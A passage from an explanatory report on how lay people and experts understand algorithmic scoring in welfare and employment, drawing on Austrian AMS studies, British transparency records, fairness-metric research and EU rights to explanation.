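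Participants read a short description of the system and learned that they would vote on its adoption, as if in a small referendum. They then had 30 minutes to question a researcher, who answered from public information without giving an opinion. For the last 15 minutes, they also had a list of questions collected from AI practitioners.

Schmude and colleagues counted 388 questions: 187 about the system's technical specifications, 89 about its use, 69 about its background and 43 about data. These totals overstate participants' interest in technical matters, because many of the technical questions and most of those about data came only after participants had received the practitioners' list, and some participants read questions from it out word for word.

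The big exception was the question of which personal attributes the system considers. Participants asked about this 31 times, mostly before they saw the list of attributes, and 28 of those questions were about the AMS algorithm. They also wanted to know how much each attribute counted and why, what the AMS hoped to achieve, how it would test and introduce the system, and whether a counsellor and a job-seeker could still have a proper conversation. Participants who considered the wristband were more likely to ask whether they could shower with it.

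Although some people asked about errors and limitations, nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they had the list. An agency that answered only spontaneous questions might therefore never mention that 15% of the Austrian model's low predictions were wrong.

Questions about purpose are hard to answer neutrally. The AMS could repeat its official aims of efficiency and consistency, but some critics saw the algorithm as a product of austerity. Schmude and colleagues note that an institution's real reasons often come from internal discussions that outsiders cannot see. Participants who thought a system risky were especially interested in those reasons, while those who thought it harmless asked how it worked.

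The answers changed many people's views of the AMS algorithm, but not all in the same direction. One counsellor learned that the variable for the regional labour market also stood in for where a person lived, and called it discriminatory. Another came to see more benefit in the system because it could save the state money. Five people voted for the algorithm, six voted against it and one declined to vote. The wristband won by eleven votes to one.

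Nine participants became more confident in their decision, but six reported that their understanding had fallen and four that it had risen. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," which could well be progress. Another participant had justified rating their own understanding highly by mentioning television programmes about AI that they watched when they couldn't sleep.

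Some people wanted to rely on someone else's judgement, and one asked the researcher whether he would have voted yes. Others doubted their opinion would make any difference. A clearer leaflet would do little for someone who believes the job agency will ignore them.

These conditions were also unusually good, since few employment offices could give each job-seeker half an hour with a well-prepared expert. For their later study of groups, Schmude and colleagues put explanations on 36 cards.

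### What the British public wanted to be told

The British government consulted the public before it designed a standard for publishing information about algorithms. CDEI, which had recommended making such publication compulsory, worked with the research firm BritainThinks to find out what people would want to see. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes the result. The firm recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and levels of trust in institutions, and 32 completed the research in April and May 2021. They joined three 90-minute video discussions in groups of six and did further tasks on an online platform.

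The participants considered software that scores video interviews for public-sector jobs, predicts where police officers will be needed, or checks number plates in a car park. None of it concerned welfare, though the recruitment software probably comes closest, since a bad result could keep someone from getting a job. Participants trusted the recruitment software least, giving it an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.7 for the police software and 7.5 for the car park software.

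Midway through the research, participants ranked nine categories of information. A category earned nine points for each first-place ranking and one for each last-place ranking.

| Information about the algorithm | Average points |
|---|---|
| How it works | 7.21 |
| Why it is used | 7.18 |
| Risks and problems | 5.82 |
| Who is affected | 5.70 |
| What data it uses | 5.12 |
| Whom to contact with questions or concerns | 4.42 |
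| Who is responsible for it | 3.88 |
| Technical details | 3.52 |
| Companies and other third parties | 2.15 |

By "how it works" people meant a short, plain account of what the algorithm does. BritainThinks had put accuracy and failure rates under "technical details", which came eighth. People had asked early on for evidence from pilot studies, which suggests they did care whether the software worked. The label "technical details" may have put them off.

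The order of importance changed when participants designed their own information sheets. Contact details became one of the top priorities because people imagined what they would need if something went wrong. Some participants thought information on risks was essential when a lot was at stake, but others feared it would cause needless worry. One said, "I'd rather not know risks and just go with it." Learning more about the police software raised one man's trust from 4 to 7 out of 10 but lowered one woman's from 7 to 5. She thought a list of risks would alarm people. An agency that mainly wants to be trusted therefore has a motive to leave the risks out, even though anyone deciding whether to accept the system needs to know them.

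Participants wanted all the information to be public but also simple, so they divided it into two tiers. Tier one is a brief notice of what the algorithm does, why it is used and where to learn more, which people should receive before or when they encounter the system. Tier two contains everything else and is available to anyone who looks for it. Most participants did not expect to read tier two unless they had a problem, but they expected journalists and researchers to read it on their behalf. They liked Helsinki's public register of algorithms, which has short summaries with a link to further detail. They thought New York's long document was meant for academics.

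For riskier systems, people wanted tier one to be personal, such as a letter or email telling a job applicant how the software had assessed their application. BritainThinks warned that just making information available would probably do little for public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it.

### What became of it in Britain's public records

The government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template for each tool, and the records appear on the government's website. According to Government Transformation's *Algorithmic transparency promotes public trust around AI*, the public engagement informed the standard's two tiers, a short explanation for the general public and a more detailed second part.

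However, tier one was useful to the participants because it would reach them without their having to look for it. In the published records, tier one is the top of a web page, and a claimant who does not know about the algorithm has no reason to visit it.

Few public bodies used the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) at first, but it became mandatory for government departments in February 2024. There were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives a total of 125 by early 2026. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) counted 12 from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's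 benefits.

Shortly before the DWP published its first record in February 2025, someone asked it for a list of the tools it planned to cover. The department refused, arguing among other things that early disclosure might lead to misunderstandings. In September 2025, Britain's information regulator ordered it to release the names (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2025). Some of the tools were already in use, and the department had set no date for publishing the remaining records.

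The record for the model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances followed in December 2025, more than four years after the model came into use. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains the purpose clearly and says the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The department also adds some randomly chosen requests to those the model picks, and does not tell the employees who decide on them which are which. This is a sensible precaution against bias, but it also means an employee cannot tell a claimant why the department singled out their request.

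The department withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the model and what data it used to develop it. It describes the inputs only as "claim characteristics". The record therefore leaves out what Schmude's participants most wanted to know about the AMS algorithm. Readers also can't work out from the record how many honest claimants the model flags.

The department withholds the details on the grounds that fraudsters could exploit them. Some of BritainThinks' participants worried that criminals could exploit details of the police software in the same way, so the public might well accept some secrecy here. But nobody outside the department can easily check whether 17 fields is the right number. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can challenge a refusal under freedom of information law but have no such route for a gap in these records.

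Claimants get little direct information about the algorithmic tools used to assess their claims. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the Department for Work and Pensions tells people when it uses such tools. The minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), referred to the department's general charter on personal information. In *You reap what you code* (2023), the Child Poverty Action Group found that Universal Credit's online system also gave inadequate reasons for decisions and did not accurately report appeal rights.

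The government says it met its target of publishing records for all the relevant departmental tools it had identified by March 2025. The duty to publish does not cover local councils, which still administer some benefits. New tools also keep appearing. In November 2026, the DWP was testing a model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

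It is unclear whether the records have helped anyone. The timeline in the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions a March 2026 evaluation of their effect on public understanding and trust but gives no results. Officials carried out the evaluation by analysing the published records, which seems a poor way to find out what the public understood.

### Do explanations help people understand?

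Most experiments on explaining decision systems to lay people come from outside welfare. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm decided university admissions. Some could see its inner workings, while others saw only its inputs and outputs. Some could also change an applicant's details and watch the result. Both seeing the inner workings and changing the details improved people's scores on a test of understanding, though changing the details took longer. Neither affected how much people trusted the decisions.

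Later results have been less encouraging. A review by Schmude and colleagues reports that when Bove and colleagues tried interactive explanations of car insurance prices, they found the opposite of the earlier benefit, possibly because people bring different expectations to insurance than to admissions. The review also describes an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay people preferred a visual explanation to a written one but had trouble reading the visual one correctly. An agency that chooses a leaflet by asking people which they like best may therefore choose one they misread.

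Schmude and colleagues cite Cheng's study as evidence that people may feel they understand less after an explanation, even though they do better when tested. A job-seeker in their own study who realised that she or he did not understand the algorithm may be an example, but they did not test participants' knowledge.

Trust is a separate outcome, and some evidence on it comes from welfare. In 2022 the Dutch researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen published two experiments, one about a refused visa and one about suspected welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the person received an explanation of the decision. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and they also increased trust in the official. But the effects differed between the two cases, so an explanation that reassures visa applicants may not reassure people suspected of fraud.

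How people respond to an explanation also depends on the decision it explains. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment that compared five styles of written explanation. The explanations generally improved understanding, but people's judgements of fairness depended more on whether the decision was favourable than on the style of explanation. This suggests that agencies may do little to make refusals more acceptable by wording them better. Explanations can still be useful, since they can help a claimant understand a refusal even if the claimant thinks it unfair.

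For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants usually understood the information in the explanations correctly. But when they needed information that an explanation left out, they tended to fill the gap with a plausible guess without noticing that they were guessing. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because reading them correctly depends on details that they hide.

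The same could easily happen in an employment office. A job-seeker who learns that an earlier AMS course lowered her score might conclude that she should refuse the next one, because she could not tell from a plain list of weights that the deduction is not evidence of harm.

More explanations, whether on a dashboard or from a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first points out what people cannot learn from the current explanation and then supplies one that covers it. In an online experiment with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The result suggests that a letter to a job-seeker should include a sentence on what the score does not mean, although the participants were not discussing their own livelihoods.

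### What a short explanation leaves out

Any explanation short enough to read omits something, and Eva's case shows how much it matters what is left out. If the AMS wrote to her about only the two factors that had affected her score most, the letter would list her earlier spell of unemployment (0.65) and her apprenticeship (0.28), both of which raised it. The letter would be accurate, but Eva would not learn that the model had deducted points for her child, her gender and her age.

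A counterfactual identifies a fact that made the difference, but it may not avoid this problem, because Eva's case has at least three such facts. She would have reached the high group if she had had no care obligations, if she had been a man, or if she had been under 30. Each statement is true but gives a different impression of the system. An agency that wanted to avoid an argument about discrimination could mention only her age.

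Eva could not act on any of this advice either. Counterfactuals are most useful when they involve something a person can change, such as a missing document in a benefit application, but most of the Austrian model's inputs are fixed or in the past. Knowing what made the difference would still help Eva object, but it would not help her improve her score, and a higher score could have meant less support anyway.

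Full disclosure has the opposite weakness. If the AMS had sent Eva all 81,000 rows of its table, she would have had every fact she needed but no realistic chance of finding it. A model as simple as Austria's could probably have come with a complete worked calculation on one page, because five weights and a starting value are manageable. Agencies can easily overlook this advantage of simple models when they compare them only on accuracy. Any short account of software that combines hundreds of inputs in complicated ways is an approximation.

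The two-tier format deals with part of the problem, since journalists and researchers can check the full version. It doesn't settle what belongs in the short version, the only one most people will read.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets someone subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 12 requires organisations to provide this in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the decision made about them or only to a general description of the system.

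The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result. An explanation should be judged by whether it enables people to challenge the decision, because that is its purpose.

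By this standard, the AMS could not have satisfied Eva by referring her to the published equation. A counterfactual explanation might be enough, but if the AMS mentioned only her age, she would not know that she could object to the deduction for care obligations, and so she probably could not challenge the decision properly.

The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers some of the information confidential must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

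This right applies with certainty only to decisions that count as automated under Article 22, which leaves a large gap in welfare. In September 2025 the Austrian court found that AMS counsellors had real authority over the result, which weakened any claim by job-seekers to an explanation of the score. A caseworker's involvement may protect a job-seeker from a mistaken score but also make it harder for her to find out how the AMS calculated it.

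Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. It covers decisions an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if an official makes the final decision. Anyone significantly affected who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. Job-seeker scoring probably belongs on that list when it determines who gets which support, although it is debatable whether a points table as simple as Austria's is an AI system.

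Article 26 also requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them. This is close to the tier-one notice that BritainThinks' participants wanted. A person has to ask for the explanation under Article 86, however, and the Act does not specify how many elements are "main" ones. An agency that stopped at two would have told Eva only about the factors in her favour.

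## Where lay and expert understanding differ

Lay people and experts can both misunderstand an automated decision system. A job-seeker may not know what a 25% threshold means, while the statistician who set it may not know which of the model's inputs job-seekers find absurd. Researchers have tested lay people's understanding far more often than experts', and mostly in recruitment and lending rather than in welfare offices.

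### How researchers test understanding

The simplest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they agree with statements such as "It is easy to follow what the system does." This measures self-reported understanding. Tested understanding requires questions with right and wrong answers. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three types. A fact question about Eva M., the fictional Austrian job-seeker, might ask what her 65% refers to. A simulation question would ask whether her chance would rise or fall if she turned 50. An articulation question would ask people to explain in their own words why she was not placed in the high group.

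How well people appear to understand a term depends a good deal on the type of question. Verheyden and colleagues asked 70 people twice about the "impact ratio", which is the rate at which software suggests a vacancy to one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Forty people picked the right meaning from a list, but 16 of them scored zero when they then had to explain the term, although the right answer was still on their screens. Of the other 30, 11 got full marks for their explanation. It is therefore hard to say what share of the 70 understood the impact ratio.

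### Feeling sure and being right

The 70 people, half of them HR employees and half job-seekers, tried out FairAware, a dashboard for checking whether software that suggests vacancies to job-seekers treats different groups equally. The data described 10,000 invented candidates, and the researchers had built in biases by age, gender and language fluency. Participants chose an attribute and named the group that fared worst, set their own weights for four measures of fairness, and looked for the cause of a bias. They spent about 17 minutes on these tasks, in an online session of a little over an hour.

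Participants' median test score was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. How well they said they understood was only weakly correlated with their later score (0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). It was more strongly correlated with how familiar they already felt with fairness measures (0.51), and those who found the tasks demanding tended to rate their understanding lower (−0.43). People seem to judge their understanding partly by how comfortable the material feels.

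HR employees were no better than job-seekers at judging their own understanding. The correlation between self-rated understanding and test scores was 0.30 for HR employees and 0.34 for job-seekers. The two groups' test scores did not differ reliably either.

Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the worst-off group. Only four named the wrong group, and most of the others gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women". Neither confidence nor test scores predicted who would succeed. Verheyden and colleagues describe time spent on the task as the only significant predictor, although they also found that successful participants were younger. More time may have helped, or careful people may have taken longer. The dashboard displays the worst scores prominently, so a patient reader could find the answer without knowing what the measures meant.

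Explanations can raise confidence without adding knowledge. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. The managers first saw it without an explanation, then with one of three: a list of important features, a statement of what would have changed the ranking, or the model's general criteria. They rated the dashboard and judged five factual statements about it, with "you can't tell" as a possible answer. On average, they rated the dashboard more highly with any of these explanations than without one.

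The general criteria lowered the number of correct answers among all managers, however much they said they knew about AI. Scores fell from about 2.7 to 2.2 out of five among those with low or medium self-rated knowledge and from 2.5 to 2.0 among the rest. Statements of what would have changed the result lowered scores among managers who said they knew little about AI and made no reliable difference to the others. The EU's top court has suggested that such statements may be a sufficient explanation. Perhaps people who have just read an explanation are less willing to answer that they can't tell. No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so fatigue could also explain some of the decline.

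The only clear gain was among managers who rated their own knowledge highly and saw the list of important features. Their average rose from 1.98 to 3.35. Kalff and Simbeck note that this group started unusually low compared with similar managers in the other groups, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

### How many mistakes people expect

Lay people generally expect software to make mistakes. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. The survey asked, for example, how many of 100 insolvent people the credit agency SCHUFA would wrongly consider solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. Across credit, reoffending, job suitability and health behaviour, people expected error rates of about 20% to 30% but would accept only 5%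 to 7%.

The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that software ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random reliable payer, so random guessing would score 50%. SCHUFA reports 81%, and the respondents' estimates implied 80% on average. The average was this close because large errors in both directions offset each other, since 46% of respondents overestimated the accuracy and 33% underestimated it. For an American system that predicts reoffending, the actual figure was 68% and the average estimate was 75%, with 61% of respondents overestimating. The paper's title therefore fits the reoffending software better than the credit score.

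Graduates were more likely to overestimate the technology's accuracy, while people who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more likely to underestimate it. Education may help people follow a technical explanation, but it evidently doesn't keep them from expecting too much of the technology.

Even the strict error rates that respondents would accept can produce many false accusations. About 21 in 1,000 people in Germany default within a year. On average, respondents would accept software that caught 20 of those 21 and wrongly flagged 58 of the 979 who pay. About three-quarters of the people it flagged would be reliable payers. Likewise, if few claimants cheat, most of the people flagged by a benefit fraud check can be honest. A claimant who hears only that the software is wrong about 6% of honest people would probably not realize this.

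### Equally accurate, but not equally harmful

A score can also be equally accurate for two groups while its mistakes fall more heavily on one of them. Suppose an employment office scores 1,000 job-seekers in a district with plenty of jobs and 1,000 in a district with few. It labels some of them "low", which means it regards them as close to hopeless cases. These numbers are invented:

| | District with many jobs | District with few jobs |
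|---|---|---|
| Low label, found no work | 160 | 400 |
| Low label, found work | 40 | 100 |
| No low label, found work | 640 | 400 |
| No low label, found no work | 160 | 100 |
| **Correct predictions** | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| **Correct low labels** | 160 of 200 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| **Low labels among people who found work** | 40 of 680 (6%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

The office can truthfully say that its predictions are 80% accurate in both districts and that its low labels are equally reliable. But among people who later found work, the office had given low labels to 20% in the district with few jobs and 6% in the other.

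Both descriptions are correct because they are based on different totals. The office starts with everyone it labelled as having a low chance of finding work and counts how many found none. A job-seeker who is able to find work cares about people like herself, so she starts with everyone who found work and counts how many had the low label. Where jobs are scarce, the office gives out more low labels, so if a fifth of those are also wrong, it mislabels a larger number of employable people.

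The relationship can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the share of people who find no work, *v* the share of low labels that are correct, and *t* the share of people without work whom the office had labelled low. The share of successful job-seekers with a low label, *f*, is then

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

In the district with few jobs, *f* is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 20%. If *v* has to stay at 80%, the office can reduce *f* to 6% only by lowering *t*, which means recognising fewer of the people who will not find work. It would have to withdraw about 350 of its 500 low labels there, and its overall accuracy in the district would drop to about 59%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when groups differ in their underlying rates and predictions are imperfect. Better programming cannot remove them, so someone has to decide which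 measure takes priority.

The right choice depends on what the office does with the label. If a low label excludes people from expensive training, as in the Austrian plan, job-seekers in the district with few jobs have the stronger complaint. If it brings them extra help, job-seekers in the other district have the stronger complaint, because the office misses half of the people there who find no work (160 of 320), compared with a fifth (100 of 500) where jobs are scarce.

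Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether people can follow rules based on such rates. They gave each of 349 people in an American online survey one of four rules for a hiring manager:

- **Demographic parity:** men and women receive job offers at the same rate.
- **Equal opportunity, false negatives:** the manager turns down the same share of qualified men as of qualified women.
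- **Equal opportunity, false positives:** the manager hires the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women.
- **Equalised odds:** both equal opportunity rules hold.

The usual objection to demographic parity is that an organisation can satisfy it by selecting unqualified people from the group with the lower rate (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*). In the example above, the office could achieve parity by assigning 300 extra low labels where jobs are plentiful, which would help nobody.

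Saha's respondents averaged 53% on the test. The rule about turning down qualified people was the hardest, with scores 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity. The harder rule uses the same kind of rate as the 6% and 20% in the example. Several respondents wrote that they did not understand why a manager would turn down qualified applicants at all. Saha and colleagues connect this with the low scores, but it is also a reasonable objection to the rule.

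Self-reported understanding had no relation to test scores in this survey. In an earlier survey, which had 147 participants and covered only demographic parity, the correlation was 0.39. Perhaps people can tell whether they have understood a simple rule but not a difficult one. The test also worked less well for the harder rules. The researchers had to drop questions that did not fit with the others, and the score for the hardest rule is based on only four questions.

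### What the experts leave out

Specialists who check a widely used German credit dataset for bias often look at just three of its 20 features: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI training to check it, and together they raised concerns about 19 of the 20. Fifteen were concerned about the feature recording whether applicants had given a telephone number, which one participant called "just nonsense". Twelve were concerned about the number of dependents, which resembles the care obligations in the Austrian model.

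Participants also preferred different measures from specialists. None chose demographic parity, which specialists commonly use. The most popular measure was whether a person's result would change if one fact about them were different, as Eva M.'s would if she had no child. For the most common combinations of feature and measure, participants tolerated average deviations of roughly 3% to 6%, whereas common professional standards allow 10% or 20%.

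The participants could be this strict without having to accept a less accurate model or a worse result on another measure. Luo and colleagues also took the experts' habits from earlier publications, so no experts did the same exercise. They left four other people out of the analysis because those four cared about whether the model used the right facts to judge an applicant's ability to repay, a kind of fairness the study did not cover. The lay participants as a whole were probably more divided than the results suggest.

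Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, had 18 people write their own criteria for the same kind of credit decision. Only 15 of the 47 criteria simply applied a measure from the standard list. Another 18 concerned procedure, meaning which facts the software may use and how much weight it may give them, whereas specialists mostly check outcomes. Three participants thought on their own to check the share of good borrowers whom the software rejects. Saha's respondents found this kind of rate hardest, so people may grasp the idea more easily when it starts as their own concern than when someone gives it to them as a rule.

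The most common procedural demand was to leave certain facts out of the decision altogether. This does not ensure equal results, as the Flemish scoring model shows, and expecting it to is a technical error. But someone may make the same demand without that error, because she thinks an office should not count her gender against her, whatever the effect on the results.

Some disagreements are about what the system is for. In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, Webb, Davoust and colleagues asked 106 people to choose among five rules for allocating 48 places on university courses. Students had rated each course from 1 to 7. An "efficiency" rule maximised the sum of everyone's ratings for the courses they were given, even if a few students ended up with courses they hated. A "maximin" rule made the lowest of those ratings as high as possible. Two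 other rules were versions of these that also favoured students with good grades, and a fifth let the best students choose first.

In Webb and colleagues' study, participants chose rules that protected the worst-off student 77% of the time and rules that maximised the total 17% of the time. The AMS's plan to concentrate support where it expected the greatest effect was closer to maximising the total. But Webb and colleagues warn against assuming that preferences in one setting apply in another, and their participants gave more weight to grades when the places were for medical specialisms. Only about a fifth of the participants had non-technical backgrounds, so the study is weak evidence about lay citizens.

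The participants did not reach a consensus through discussion. In an earlier study of the same kind, *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, Webb, Patel and colleagues (2019) also found that people with the same information chose different rules and justified them differently. A clearer explanation would probably not have made them agree.

### Should people who understand more count for more?

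Verheyden and colleagues propose that organisers should give more weight to people who have shown that they understand the measures when combining participants' preferences into a shared policy. They worry that a confident but mistaken participant could mislead a whole group. Weighting might even protect that participant's own interests, since someone who wants equal treatment but reads a measure backwards will ask for the opposite.

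Their paper contains an example of how easily this happens. It describes hypothetical people who think a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair, "when it actually indicates the opposite". By the paper's own definition, however, these people are right, because a ratio close to 1 means a group receives suggestions almost as often as the most favoured group, and a value below 0.8 is the warning sign. An organiser who relied on the paper's claim to mark a test would have reduced the influence of participants who had understood the measure.

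The democratic objection is that people are entitled to an equal say in how public power treats them, whether or not they do well in tests. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes, and few democrats today would agree. Southern US states later used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. A quiz at a citizens' panel has far lower stakes, but it could also favour people who already have more influence. In Saha's survey, respondents with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. Weighting people's views by such scores would probably reduce the influence of many of those who depend most on employment offices and benefits.

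Supporters of weighting votes by understanding can cite another of Saha's findings, that people who understood a rule better liked it slightly less. The correlation was only 0.11, but if the pattern is real, a simple vote may understate how much people would object if they understood the rule. That is a good reason to make sure participants understand the system, but it hardly justifies discounting the views of those who don't.

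FairAware's results also count against giving high scorers extra weight. Test scores did not predict who found the worst-off group, so this weighting would not have favoured the people who did that task well. Nearly three-quarters of the marks were for questions about the dashboard's combined fairness score. Someone could do badly on those questions and still have a well-founded view on whether mothers should lose points for having children.

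Tests would be better used to decide who needs further explanation. Verheyden and colleagues also suggest this, proposing short quizzes followed by help with whatever people got wrong. Guidance may help a lot. In the study where Luo and colleagues let people write their own criteria, participants spent about 95 minutes with a researcher and then averaged 89 out of 100 on a test. That test was entirely multiple choice, so the result is not comparable with FairAware's 43%, but it suggests that what people understand after 15 minutes alone with a dashboard is a poor guide to what they can learn.

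After such help, organisers could count every vote equally and also publish how the people who passed the test had voted. If the two results differed, the panel could revisit the points people had misunderstood and vote again. Organisers could also usefully test the officials and designers on what happens to a job-seeker after she gets a low score.

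## Reasoning about a job-seeker scoring system alone and in groups

People who convene citizens' panels assume that participants judge a system better after discussing it. Schmude and colleagues recorded what happens during such discussion. They explained the Austrian AMS algorithm to 43 people without technical knowledge, 12 alone and 31 in eight groups of three to five, and asked everyone whether the employment service should introduce it. Two of the groups consisted of job-seekers, and four of people who advise or train the unemployed or do related work.

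### The cards and the tasks

Participants first read an invented newspaper article, which told them about as much as they might have learned from the media. In the article, employers welcomed the system, and a union representative accepted it as long as counsellors could overrule it and people with poor prospects still got support. Participants then wrote on anonymous slips how well they understood the system, whether they wanted it and how sure they were.

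The full explanation came on 36 printed cards, each with a question and a short answer. Schmude and colleagues sorted the cards into four categories of nine.

| Category | Examples of questions on the cards |
|---|---|
| Data | How large is the data set? What does it not represent? |
| System details | What are the exact weights? How accurate are the predictions? |
| Usage | How could the system make counsellors' work easier or more difficult? |
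| Context | Why did the designers select these features? Can people appeal? |

Each category covered three topics at three levels of detail. Participants received the 12 basic cards at the start and could ask for any of the other 24.

Participants then applied the cards to Harald G., a fictional 49-year-old waiter. He has had a knee operation and long periods without work, and has spent a lot of time caring for his mother, but is now free again and eager to retrain. Participants had to say whether he can correct the data about him (yes), which group the system puts him in (low), what support he will get (stabilisation and closer support, not training courses) and whether he can appeal (no).

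The question about Harald's group required some arithmetic. In Holl and colleagues' published equation, everyone starts with 0.10 points. Harald gains 0.28 for his apprenticeship and loses 0.13 for his age, 0.67 for his knee and 0.74 for having worked less than three-quarters of the past four years. His total of −1.16 converts to a 24% chance. The equation does not take into account his eagerness to retrain.

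Participants could also estimate Harald's group from the rough weights on a basic card, but he is so close to the 25% threshold that a sensible estimate could easily have put him in the wrong group. The expected answer also seems to simplify the real system, in which the low group depends on the long-term chance, while the published equation gives the short-term chance. The question about appeals is slightly ambiguous because, according to the relevant card, Harald has no legal right of appeal but can ask his counsellor for a correction. Some participants who answered "yes" may have meant this.

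### People alone solved more tasks

People who worked alone solved 3.2 of the four tasks on average, and group members solved 2.2. Random guessing would get 1.7 right on average, because two tasks had two possible answers and two had three. All five members of one group, job trainers and their colleagues, solved all four. The other seven groups averaged 1.8, hardly better than guessing.

Schmude and colleagues think that people could concentrate better alone than in groups. Participants working alone often calculated Harald's exact chance, which no group did. They also asked for at least as many cards as whole groups did, and several read through an entire category in one go.

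But the comparison favoured those who worked alone. They had 20 minutes to explore the cards and 20 for the tasks, while groups had 15 for each because they needed another ten minutes to reach a verdict. Eleven of the 12 who worked alone had also been to university, compared with about half of the group members. Among university-educated participants, the averages were 3.2 alone and 2.9 in groups, a gap that the extra time could easily explain.

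The researchers did not randomly assign people to work alone or in a group. They recruited most of the groups through organisations, so some members were colleagues who already trusted each other. The scores are therefore weak evidence that working in a group hinders understanding. They are better evidence that half an hour with the cards was not enough for many people to apply them to a single case.

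Participants' ratings of their own understanding showed almost no overall gain. Of the 43 participants, 20 gave the same rating before and after, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. One job-seeker's rating rose from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale after solving two of the four tasks, while the rating of a participant in another group who solved all four fell from 4 to 3.

Yet people said in the interviews that they had learned something. One explained that a "good" understanding after the cards was much better informed than a "good" one before. Schmude and colleagues conclude that people rate their understanding relative to how much information they know exists, and the cards had shown them that there was more of it. If that is right, ratings before and after an explanation are on different scales, and an agency can learn very little from the difference between them. The researchers suggest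 also asking people how much information they feel they have.

### How groups shared the work

At their best, group members read different cards, told each other what they had found and asked about anything they did not understand. Schmude and colleagues call the result shared understanding.

Groups sometimes shared ideas without using the cards. One group of counsellors and trainers went through Harald's attributes one by one to decide whether he could change his data. They reasoned that he could not change his age but could have children or switch careers, and that he did not have to mention his knee. They correctly concluded that he could change his data, but they had confused changing the record with changing his life. A card on whether people can correct their data would have given them the information they needed.

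People also left the hard parts to whoever seemed most capable. In Group B, from a civil society organisation, one member thanked a colleague for working through what the member called "a math problem". The colleague solved three tasks, while the member who thanked them solved one. Delegating the calculations let the whole group discuss the weights, but evidently did not teach everyone enough to answer the questions.

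A card comparing two fictional job-seekers prompted a lively discussion in Group G, whose members worked in counselling and training. Schifteh, who has a degree and would work in IT, has a 30% chance of finding work, while Martin, a cleaner with only compulsory schooling, has a 52% chance. The group found this strange, and one member pointed out that Schifteh even lost points for living in Favoriten, a district of Vienna.

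The same group then had trouble with Harald's case. The basic card gave only rough weights, and the exact ones were on a more detailed card, so one member kept asking why the two differed. Another reasoned that Harald must be above 25% because Schifteh, who also had two minuses, was above 30%. This estimate was reasonable but off by about one percentage point.

### Votes that moved in both directions

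Seven of the eight groups rejected the algorithm, but their members were less united than this suggests. Everyone voted on an anonymous slip before seeing the cards, and group members cast a second anonymous vote after their group's verdict.

| Who took part | Tasks solved, on average | In favour before | Group verdict | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retired volunteers | 1.3 | 1 of 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
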